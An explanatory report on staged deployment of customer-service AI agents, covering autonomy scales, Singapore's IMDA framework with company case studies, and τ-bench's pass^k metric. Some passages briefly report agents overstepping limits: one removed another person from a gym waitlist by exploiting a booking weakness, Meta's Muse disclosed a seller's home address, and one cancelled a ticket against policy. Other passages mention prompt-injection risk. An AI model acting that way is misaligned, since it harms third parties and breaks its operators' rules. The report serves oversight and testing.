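# Criteria for graduated deployment of customer-facing AI agents

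## What a customer-facing agent is and what a deployment level sets

A customer-facing AI agent is an AI system that deals directly with a company's customers and can take actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or changing the address on an account. Many companies introduce these agents in steps, a practice called graduated deployment. An agent may begin by drafting replies for employees, later answer some customers by itself, and later still move money, as evidence about its behaviour builds up. The hard part is deciding what evidence a company should have before it takes each step. There is no agreed scale of steps or set of thresholds, although researchers have begun to propose ways of rating an agent's readiness, including CAGE-1 and Agent Reliability Profiles.

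The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes that the agent works for someone. Anthropic's definition is based on language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which emphasizes that the model picks the next step. A system that handles refunds fits both definitions, and following a single request is the easiest way to see what it adds to an ordinary chatbot.

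### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online retailer that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. A chatbot that only answers would pass the message and the retailer's instructions to a language model, which would produce a paragraph about the returns policy. The customer would still have to fill in a form or wait for an employee.

An agent has more parts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists a model, instructions and memory, which a chatbot may also have, and then planning, tools, protocols that connect the model to the tools, controls, and logging. In the kettle case they work together like this:

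1. The software around the model puts together a block of text: the retailer's instructions, the customer's message, anything relevant from memory, and a description of each tool that the model may call.
2. The model outputs a request to look up the order, where a chatbot's model would have output a reply.
3. The software checks that the agent may read that record, queries the customer database and returns the result to the model: one kettle, $38, delivered six days ago.
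4. The policy allows refunds within 30 days, so the model outputs a request to refund $38 on that order.
5. The software checks the request against the retailer's limits, then either passes it to the payment system or holds it for an employee.
6. The payment system confirms the refund, the model writes a reply to the customer, and the log keeps a record of every step.

The model only produces text. The retailer's software moves money in response to certain kinds of text, so the software is also the place to block a payment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls one such limit tool fencing. The refund tool rejects any amount over a cap before the request has any effect outside the system. Instructing the model to stay under the cap is a weaker safeguard because the model may misapply the instruction or a persistent customer may get the model to ignore it.

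Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. The index documents 30 widely used products and includes only those that can change things in their environment as well as read them. By that test, an assistant that only looks up orders would not be an agent. The looser usage, which includes such assistants, is more practical for graduated deployment because a retailer can let a read-only assistant pay refunds by adding a single tool. Safin and Balta similarly observe that one deployment may give a model read access to a database and another may give the same model write access.

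### Action space, autonomy and exposure

A deployment level is a defined combination of three settings. The action space is the set of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without a person's approval. Exposure is how many and which kinds of customers the agent deals with.

Safin and Balta divide the action space, which they call agency, into five levels. At the lowest level, the model works only on text that someone supplies. The next levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside systems, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. The highest level adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They insist that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a manager's signature does not make a bank transfer easier to recall. This is a problem for a retailer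 that wants its agent to start with refunds it can take back, because a refund is a payment. Safin and Balta's remedy is write staging, in which the agent creates a provisional entry that takes effect later. For example, the refund might stay pending for a day, and an employee could cancel it before any money leaves.

Their two axes leave out exposure. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, groups an agent's users with its workflow, systems, data and jurisdictions under "operational context". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) comes closer to treating exposure as a separate setting. It scores an agent on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority and "blast radius", which gets its top score when the agent is enterprise-wide or public-facing. A top score on any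 one dimension puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers. This is a sensible warning, but it applies to every public-facing agent, whether the agent can only track parcels or can pay out thousands of dollars. A retailer therefore cannot use the tier to decide when an agent that tracks parcels should be allowed to make such payments.

A retailer can widen each setting while the other two stay where they are:

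- **Action space:** it gives the agent a refund tool, but an employee still approves every refund and the customers are the same.
- **Autonomy:** it keeps that tool and those customers and drops the approval for refunds under $50.
- **Exposure:** it changes neither the tool nor the approval rule and opens the agent to a second country.

Widening exposure adds risk even though the agent does nothing new. An agent that mishandles one refund in 200 makes one mistake every two days if it handles 100 refunds a day, and 50 mistakes a day if it handles 10,000. New customers also bring requests that earlier customers never made.

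In practice the settings constrain one another. Safin and Balta argue that greater autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent can be reliable only if it is limited to actions the model can handle alone. They illustrate this trade-off with curves that they describe as qualitative. In one of their worked examples, a public body gave an agent more autonomy without changing its tools. The agent sorted incoming documents and emailed them to the right department, and at first an expert could be required to confirm each dispatch. As accuracy improved, the designers left that check out of the production system and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta don't report the accuracy or the threshold that justified the change.

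### The refund agent and its five stages

The stages below and the retailer with the cracked kettle are fictitious and serve as a running example. No standards body has adopted these stages, and the cap and the holding period are also examples.

| Stage | Action space | Autonomy | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | All tools, connected to copies of the retailer's systems | Runs alone; staff examine the results | No customers |
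| Draft | Reads orders and policies; writes draft replies | An employee checks and sends every reply | Customers receive its words only through staff |
| Answer | Reads orders and policies; sends replies | Replies go out unapproved; staff decide every refund | A small share of customers |
| Limited action | Also issues refunds up to $50, each held for a day | No approval under the cap; staff decide the rest | The same share, or a somewhat larger one |
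| Broad action | Refunds, exchanges and account changes | Acts alone in most cases; exceptions go to people | Nearly all customers |

Moving the agent to a higher stage is a promotion, and moving it to a lower one is a demotion. A promotion does not always raise every setting. Test allows the most freedom of action because nothing in it reaches a customer or a real account. The promotion from Draft to Answer changes both autonomy and exposure, so if complaints then rise, the retailer will struggle to tell whether the lack of employee review or the direct contact with customers caused the increase. It could limit the confusion by releasing unreviewed replies first to a group of customers for whom staff have already been checking drafts, and adding other groups later.

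### Levels defined by the user's role

Several of these frameworks take their autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can keep the model, tools and environment the same and still choose how much the user takes part. Its five levels are named for the role left to the user.

At level 1 the user is an **operator**, who does the planning and gives the agent particular subtasks. At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**, who shares the planning and execution with the agent and can edit or take over its work at any time. At level 3 the user is a **consultant**. The agent does most of the planning and execution but asks the user for expertise and preferences, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4 the user is an **approver**, involved only when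 the agent gets stuck, needs credentials or reaches a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an **observer**, who has an activity log and can intervene only with an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they accept that it can make sense in a closed environment. The refund agent's Test stage is a closed environment.

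Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, along with an "autonomy case" containing evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. One way to find the level is an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a stand-in user gives it progressively more help in later rounds until it succeeds. The least help the agent needs to succeed indicates its level.

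The renewal rule is the most useful part of the scheme for a retailer. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, so the refund agent would need a new review on the day it gained the power to pay refunds. However, the scheme is a proposal. It also caps autonomy, so ten times as many customers making the same kinds of request would not obviously require a new certificate.

The levels are harder to apply to customer service than to the research assistant that Feng and colleagues use as their example. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which in the kettle case is the customer. Under that definition, a level 4 refund agent would ask the customer to approve the refund, and a customer who wants the money will say yes. That confirmation would catch a refund for the wrong item but not one that the retailer should not pay. Only an employee, who made no request,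 could catch that. The agent therefore has at least two ratings in the Limited action stage, where the customer supplies details and preferences, rather like a consultant, while the employee is an observer of small refunds and an approver of large ones.

Staufer and colleagues found a related split when they applied the levels to real products. On business platforms for building agents, the person designing the agent often worked at level 1 or 2, while the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, rate levels 1 to 3 during design and level 5 when a data change triggers them automatically.

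Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) note in *From Tool to Agent* that the person who deals with a workplace AI system may not have chosen its autonomy and may not be responsible for its results. They interviewed 16 workers, five of them in banking, where automated systems approved or refused loans and staff had to explain the outcome to customers. The sample is small and none of the systems was a customer-service agent, but an employee who handles a complaint about a refund that the agent refused would be in a similar position.

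The simplest fix is to measure autonomy relative to the company's own staff and to count customers as part of exposure. IMDA's adaptation of the levels is consistent with this, since it refers to "a human" where Feng and colleagues refer to the user. Its example of a step needing human approval is a payment above a preset amount, and the refund agent's cap works on the same principle.

### Why capability and permission get separate ratings

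Graded scales of automation go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which set out ten levels. Liu and colleagues trace a line from those levels to the car industry's SAE levels of driving automation and to recent scales for AI. Zheng, Dong and colleagues object in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) that analogies with driving tend to blur the difference between what a system can do and what its owner lets it do.

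Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate an agent's capability separately from the autonomy it is allowed. Reviewers first place the agent on a capability scale from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. That rating caps the allowed autonomy level, which runs from A1, where a person invokes every task, to A5, where the organisation sets policy and the agent acts within it. They then choose a level with acceptable risk, at or below the cap. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent needs a redesign.

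They compare this with ordinary employment, in which someone fully able to do a task may still need a manager's approval. The World Economic Forum similarly compares an agent to a new employee, whose scope grows as trust does, but adds that the comparison is limited because an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect.

If the retailer combined capability and permission into a single score, a better model could raise the score and give the agent more permission, even though a wrong refund would cost as much as before. A wave of fraud could make it prudent to lower the score, even though the agent had become no worse at its work. With two ratings, the retailer can lower the agent's permission without changing its capability rating.

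Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with two of ExxonMobil's own systems, neither of which deals with customers. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its reviewers rated it C4 but allowed only A3, with a person supervising, because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It was rated C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues give no data on whether the lower level prevented any harm, and they accept that an agent may run at its full capability when its owner understands the risks and manages them well.

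An agent's capability still affects what it is permitted to do. Safin and Balta expect that a stronger model can sometimes act without an approval that a weaker one needed, because its error rate is low enough. A high pass rate in the Test stage is therefore a reason for the retailer to consider promoting the agent, but the decision also depends on factors that IMDA lists, such as the scope of the agent's actions and whether they can be reversed.

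## Singapore's framework for tiered autonomy and phased rollout

IMDA treats risk as the harm a failure would do combined with how likely it is, and lists five factors for each. The harm depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can reach outside systems, how wide its range of actions is, and how reversible those actions are. The likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, the agent's exposure to outside systems, whether another company supplies or runs it, and the complexity of the system as a whole. Outside systems appear in both lists because an agent that sends data to another company can leak it, and an agent that reads the open web may pick up instructions planted by an attacker.

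A refund agent is highly exposed even if it never opens a web page, because it regularly receives messages from strangers. Neither of IMDA's lists includes the number of customers an agent serves, although IMDA describes the lists as non-exhaustive. After weighing the factors, a company may conclude that ordinary software with fixed steps would work better than an agent. If it still chooses an agent, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and IMDA gives no numerical threshold for this.

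Josephine Teo, who heads Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), launched the framework at Davos in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), MDDI called the framework a "living document" and invited companies to send in case studies. Version 1.5 followed in May, with a further update in June, after more than 60 companies had sent feedback. Most of the practical detail is in the case studies.

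### How Dayos sorted its tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an AI agent. IMDA reports that the agent reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

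Tier 1 covers 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status inquiries. Mistakes do little harm and are fully reversible, so no engineer takes part. The agent proposes a fix, the employee who raised the ticket accepts it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. The agent also records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly.

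Tier 2 covers the 30% of tickets where a mistake would do moderate harm and be only partly reversible. Examples are failed connections between systems and updates to the chart of accounts. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before it is applied.

The remaining 10% of tickets make up Tier 3, which covers production deployments and changes to security and permissions. The agent does not work on these. Dayos plans to reconsider particular Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in real use.

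Retiring the old system took 45 days and saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees. IMDA gives no error rate for any tier, so readers can't tell whether Dayos set the boundaries between tiers correctly. The boundary between access requests in Tier 1 and permission modifications in Tier 3 looks hard to draw, because giving someone access usually means modifying a permission. Since the agent sorts the tickets, it could misread one and act alone on a request that Dayos didn't intend it to handle.

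The role of the third question is also unclear, since Dayos describes its tiers only by severity and reversibility. If a mistake would be serious and there are far too many cases to review, that could be a reason to keep the agent away from the task, but a company under pressure could treat it as a reason to drop the review.

### Four refund actions under the same scoring

The table applies the three questions to the fictional retailer. The scores are illustrative, and Dayos has not published a scale or a rule for combining them.

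| Action | Severity of a mistake | Reversibility | Feasibility of review | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | Low | High, since a second message can correct the first | Poor at high volume | 1 |
| Refund $38, held for a day | Low for a single payment | Full during the hold, poor afterwards | Realistic for a sample | 1 |
| Refund $400, paid at once | Moderate | Poor, since the customer would have to return the money | Good, if such refunds are rare | 2 |
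| Change the email address on an account | High, since a thief could then reset the password | Partial, since staff can restore the address but not undo what the thief did | Good, if such changes are rare | 3 |

If 10,000 customers a day ask about parcels and each check takes one minute, reviewing every answer would require about 21 employees working eight-hour days. Auditing a sample is the only realistic choice, and a wrong answer rarely does much harm.

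The $38 refund belongs in Tier 1 only because of the hold. Without it, the payment would be hard to recover, and Tier 2 would be safer. Severity is also low only if mistakes are isolated, but a customer who finds a story the agent always believes can reuse it or share it with others.

Under the Dayos scheme, the agent would not change email addresses at all, but the retailer's plan includes account changes in the refund agent's Broad action stage. That category is too coarse, because correcting a delivery address before dispatch is far less dangerous than changing the email address that controls the login. The retailer would do better to score each change separately and have staff handle changes to the login address.

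The retailer should score refusals as actions too. Refusing a valid claim costs the customer with the cracked kettle $38, but the retailer may overlook that loss because it pays nothing out.

### Approval checkpoints and limits in software

Besides sorting tasks, a company has to decide where the agent must stop and wait for a person. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create legal liability
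- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

Taken literally, the entry on irreversible actions would keep the refund agent in its Draft stage permanently, since a reply is a communication and a refund is a payment. When a member of parliament asked in May about agents that deal with the public, the ministry was similarly strict, answering that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review (MDDI, 2026). Elsewhere in the framework, however, IMDA describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a preset amount. The two positions are compatible only if some payments are small enough to exempt,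 and IMDA does not explain how to choose the amount. Holding refunds for a day helps only if an employee checks the queue.

IMDA also advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, companies can require the reviewer to write a justification. They should also track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how fast they respond, to check whether they are approving by reflex. When nobody is available to approve an action, the default should be to deny it.

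IMDA prefers to limit the agent itself through software rather than prompts, as in the retailer's cap on the refund tool. A company should block any tool it does not want an agent to use and build any required order of steps into the workflow. IMDA makes an exception for risks that fixed rules capture badly, such as harmful content, which another model may filter better.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, provides the most detailed example involving money. Its payroll agent calculates salaries, checks expense claims and pays staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access, the expense limits, and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs any that it doesn't allow. The agent never receives salary figures or bank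 details, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing them.

The ceiling on the total is worth copying. With only a $50 cap per refund, the retailer's agent could still pay out $50,000 in a thousand wrong refunds, whereas a daily ceiling would stop it much sooner. But a retailer cannot predict its refunds as closely as a company can predict its payroll, and after a bad batch of kettles, a tight ceiling would delay refunds to honest customers.

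### Phasing by users, tools and systems

IMDA recommends that companies test an agent before deployment for whether it completes its tasks, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and handles errors. They should repeat the tests because the same input can produce different behaviour. Since no test can cover everything, IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout, which a company can control by starting with trained or experienced users, more secure tools, or lower-risk internal systems. Restricting users limits exposure, and restricting tools or systems limits the agent's action space. IMDA does not include autonomy in this list, although approval checkpoints can restrict an agent's autonomy.

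GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, used all three when it introduced AI coding assistants. It tested the assistants against common failures and attacks, then released Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use them, because the agency could train a small group inside one organisation. The assistants could plan and carry out work in a developer's environment but could not connect to servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools and data. GovTech also restricted them to systems that had lower levels of data access and were not critical infrastructure.

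During this phase, GovTech prepared the controls for the next one. It began setting up central logging and monitoring, and tried out a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Testers posing as attackers then checked whether the new guardrails held.

The second phase was just beginning when IMDA described it. GovTech planned to extend the assistants to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. MCP access would expand separately, reaching GovTech's developers first and the rest of government later, starting with the design tool Figma. The newest tools would therefore go to the most experienced users. A retailer could similarly try a new refund tool with the agent's existing customers before launching the agent in a new country.

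GovTech also changed its controls based on what it had learned. To spare developers constant approval requests, it let them choose sandboxes built into the operating system, where an agent can run some commands without asking. It had also found that its route to MCP servers required complex local containers and self-hosted infrastructure, so it switched to the coding tools' own sandboxes and a managed Cloudflare gateway where these were available. The sandboxes allowed the assistants more autonomy because technical limits replaced some human approvals.

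GovTech's clearest condition for starting the second phase was that certain controls had to exist and withstand an attack. IMDA reports no error rate, incident count or minimum period that GovTech required. The drug company MSD, another case study, also makes greater autonomy depend on controls. It is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it will not enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. MSD also varies its reviews across five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may need an architecture review and testing.

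This kind of condition is easy to verify. Before the refund agent enters its Limited action stage, the retailer can check that the cap rejects a $51 refund, that an employee can cancel a pending payment and that the log records both events. Those checks don't measure how often the agent makes the wrong decision on a $38 refund. The retailer would need a measured success rate for that, along with a rule for acting on it, and the framework provides neither.

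### From employees to the public

Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain systems for verifying data, runs 26 AI agents across almost all its departments. It gives these internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate work between teams. Howard, its first external-facing agent, answers questions about the company and its AI system. Stability judged Howard riskier because untrusted outsiders could compromise it, so the company added three sets of controls, which IMDA describes.

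Howard has a separate memory that contains only data the internal agents select for it. Employees vet messages from outsiders before Howard receives them, and filter out attacks and questions meant to extract personal data or trade secrets. Stability also configured Howard with guardrails and "personality protocols" to make it less likely to disclose sensitive information. The company expects to drop the vetting as Howard becomes safer and more reliable, but IMDA gives no test for when to do so.

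Howard is the closest of the case studies to a customer-service agent, but its main safeguard, having people vet incoming messages, would be hard to copy. A company can do this for a demonstration agent, but a retailer with 10,000 conversations a day would need much of the staff that the agent was supposed to relieve. Vetting is also aimed at hostile messages, so it would not help an honest customer who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer. The refund agent's Draft stage addresses that problem by having employees check the replies.

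The methods that worked inside Dayos and GovTech also depend on who the users are. GovTech could train its first users, which a retailer cannot do with the public. A Dayos employee who confirms a password reset usually wants the same outcome as the company, but some customers who confirm a refund are not entitled to one. The audits would also have to change. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, an agent that mishandles one refund in 200 would make 7 mistakes between audits at 100 refunds a day and 700 at 10,000 a day. A reviewer who checks a sample would find only some of them, and the one-day hold on most of the payments would already have expired.

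An agent can also harm people who never used it. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) recounts two examples that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave in October 2026 while launching IMDA's new Starter Kit for testing agents. An agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A check only of whether the agent had secured a booking or arranged a sale could have missed the harm in both cases. The Starter Kit therefore covers the tools, data and permissions that an agent uses along the way as well as the result.

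City Developments Limited, a property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal business data to employees who had no right to see it. Testers from Knovel Engineering logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about restricted data. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. A retailer could run the same test on a customer service agent by logging in to one customer account and trying to get another customer's orders and address.

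As customers cannot receive training, IMDA relies on telling them what they are dealing with. It recommends that a company give them five kinds of information:

1. their own responsibilities, such as double-checking what the agent tells them
2. the fact that they are dealing with an agent, stated in the interface when the interaction happens and not only in separate documentation
3. the actions and decisions that the agent has authority to take
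4. how the company collects, stores and uses their data
5. a human contact for malfunctions and for decisions they are unhappy with

For the refund agent, the third item could be a short notice that the agent can refund up to $50 and that staff decide larger claims. Workday, a business software company, also lists what its internal agents cannot do. The advice to double-check is the weakest item, since many customers ask the agent because they don't know the policy, and they cannot see the retailer's records.

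### Changes that call for a new review

An agent may change after it passes review, so IMDA advises companies to define in advance which events trigger a new one. It groups these triggers into four types: technical, such as a new model or a modified tool; environmental, such as a shift in the business; performance, which covers anomalous behaviour and worsening results; and regulatory, which covers changes in the law. The depth of the review depends on the risk. A refined prompt may need only a light review, but a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. A critical change affecting high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

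If the retailer's supplier replaces the underlying model, the refund agent would therefore need a full review even though its permissions are the same. Raising the cap from $50 to $100 would also require a full review because it changes the agent's autonomy. Opening the agent to a second country would trigger a review as a change in the business, while the autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues might not cover that kind of expansion. If staff began cancelling more pending refunds, that would be a performance trigger, and the agent might be demoted after the review.

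The treatment of prompts is questionable. If the returns policy is part of the agent's instructions, replacing "30 days from delivery" with "30 days from purchase" is a small edit that changes which customers get refunds. The retailer would be safer classifying a change by its effect on customers than by the part of the system it touches. Gradual growth is another weakness, because an agent could go from 100 refunds a day to 10,000 without any single event that clearly calls for a review. A retailer that buys its agent from another company may also not find out about a new model unless the contract requires the supplier to report it.

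### Guidance without thresholds

The framework is voluntary. When member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, MDDI did not specify a trigger and said it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents. In August, another member asked what standard of care applies to companies that deploy agents without human review of individual decisions. MDDI (2026) referred to the framework and said controls should be proportionate to an agent's risks and autonomy.

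There are good reasons to avoid fixed rules at this stage. MDDI (2026) told parliament in February that testing standards for AI were still developing, and Fintech News Singapore reports Teo as saying that the errors and risks of agents are "not completely well understood". A single pass mark would also suit few companies. A required success rate of 99% might be needlessly strict for parcel tracking and far too lax for changes to login details. GovTech's experience is perhaps the best argument for flexibility. If a rule written in October 2025 had required local containers, GovTech would have had to keep a control that it later found cumbersome.

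Companies still have legal duties even though the guidance is voluntary. MDDI (2025) pointed out that broad laws such as the Personal Data Protection Act already cover many AI risks. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) likewise describes a system of existing laws and voluntary frameworks, with no comprehensive AI statute.

This flexibility lets the company that stands to gain from promoting an agent set the standard for promotion. One retailer could let its agent pay $50 refunds after a week without complaints, another could wait for six months of audited results, and both could say they had followed the framework. A company can reduce the problem by writing down its thresholds before it sees the results, but IMDA does not ask for that.

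Outside testing may help. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, accredited its first five testing firms in October, including Knovel. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific testing skills, so an accredited firm may not be qualified to test a refund agent. A company would still have to decide which test results are good enough.

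Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, reports that the government is reviewing how to strengthen its existing frameworks for more autonomous systems. The most concrete plan concerns payments. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keep auditable records of what it did. This would help stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but someone would still have to decide how much authority to give it.

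## τ-bench and the measurement of repeated success

Singapore's framework leaves companies to decide how much success is enough. A retailer that wants to set its own pass mark first needs a way to measure success. One widely used benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, is τ-bench (or tau-bench) from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can get the necessary details from a customer, follow a company's rules, and do so every time.

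### One task from start to finish

The retail tasks use an invented database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. According to the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

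The task is difficult because the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. A successful agent looks Mei up by name and postcode, opens her order and finds the prices of the other beds and chairs. It tells her that returning the bottle would save $54.04, that the exchange would save $41.64, and that she has to choose one. She picks the return. The policy requires her explicit confirmation, so the agent asks for it before calling the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card.

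When the conversation ends, software compares the database with a copy that contains only the correct change. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The wording of its replies and the number of records it looked up do not affect the score.

This grading is fast and objective, but it works only if each task has one right outcome. Yao and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the customers' instructions to remove ambiguity, and ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find the ones that still caused problems. Tasks with one right outcome can't test discretion, such as whether to accept a late return from a customer who missed the deadline because she was in hospital. The grading also misses some broken rules, so an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would still pass.

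### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The original benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In just over half of the 36 retail failures they examined, GPT-4o filled in a tool request incorrectly or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter, it chose the wrong kind of action, and in the rest it left part of the request undone.

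Sierra has extended the benchmark twice. Victor Barres, one of its developers, dates the second version, τ², to June 2025 and the third, τ³, to March 2026. The second version added a telecom support domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on their own phone. *τ³-Bench* added spoken conversations, corrections to older tasks, and a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

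Other organisations now run the tests. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models, has a *τ²-Bench* leaderboard for the airline tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* covers telecom. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted three of the domains for Japan in *J-tau* and repaired faulty tasks.

| Tasks | Date | Model | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
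| Retail, original | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline, original | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | About 25% | Sierra |
| Voice, with realistic noise and interruptions | March 2026 | Systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI | 26–38% | Sierra |
| Airline, retail and telecom in Japanese | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4% | Yano and colleagues |
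| Airline, τ² | 20 November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | OpenRouter |
| Telecom, τ² | 2026 | JT-35B-Flash | 99.1% | Artificial Analysis |

These tests use different tasks and different simulated customers, so they support only broad comparisons. Agents now complete nearly all the telecom tasks. On the airline leaderboard, the top 30 entries are within about four points of each other, and many vary by two or three points between runs, so their ranking is not very informative. Banking was much harder in March. GPT-5.2 had to find the right documents as well as apply them, but Sierra reports that performance rose only to 40% when the agent received exactly the documents it needed.

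### Deriving pass^k

An average score doesn't show whether an agent treats the same request the same way each time. In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. OpenRouter found that GPT-4o mini correctly refused in one run but cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund in another.

Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. The older measure, pass@k, gives the probability of at least one success in k attempts. That suits programming, where a developer can test several answers and keep one that works, but not refunds, which a retailer can't pay in several different ways to find the correct one.

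Nobody knows p, so a tester has to estimate it by running the task n times and counting the successes, c. The obvious estimate of p^k is (c/n)^k, but this is too high on average. A better method considers every possible group of k trials from the n that took place. There are C(n,k) such groups, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these, C(c,k) contain only successes. The estimate for the whole benchmark is therefore:

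pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

The estimate is right on average because each group of k independent attempts has a p^k chance of containing no failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 8 trials of one task. For k = 4, there are 70 possible groups and 35 contain no failure, so the estimate is 50%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would have given 59%. For k = 8, the only group includes the failure, so the estimate is 0. The tester needs at least k trials of every task, and more than k for a less erratic estimate.

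Agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^8:

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The first figure is 0.9^8, or 0.430. The second is the average of 1 and 0.8^8 (0.168), or 0.584. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally likely to fail and rises as failures become concentrated in particular tasks.

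A retailer can do more about failures concentrated in certain tasks than about failures spread evenly across all of them. If its agent always fails at exchanges involving two payment cards, the retailer can send those exchanges to staff and let the agent handle everything else. If the agent fails one time in ten at everything, the retailer has no particular category to send to staff. GPT-4o in 2024 was closer to the first case. Had it succeeded 61% of the time on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its measured pass^8 was just under 25%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others.

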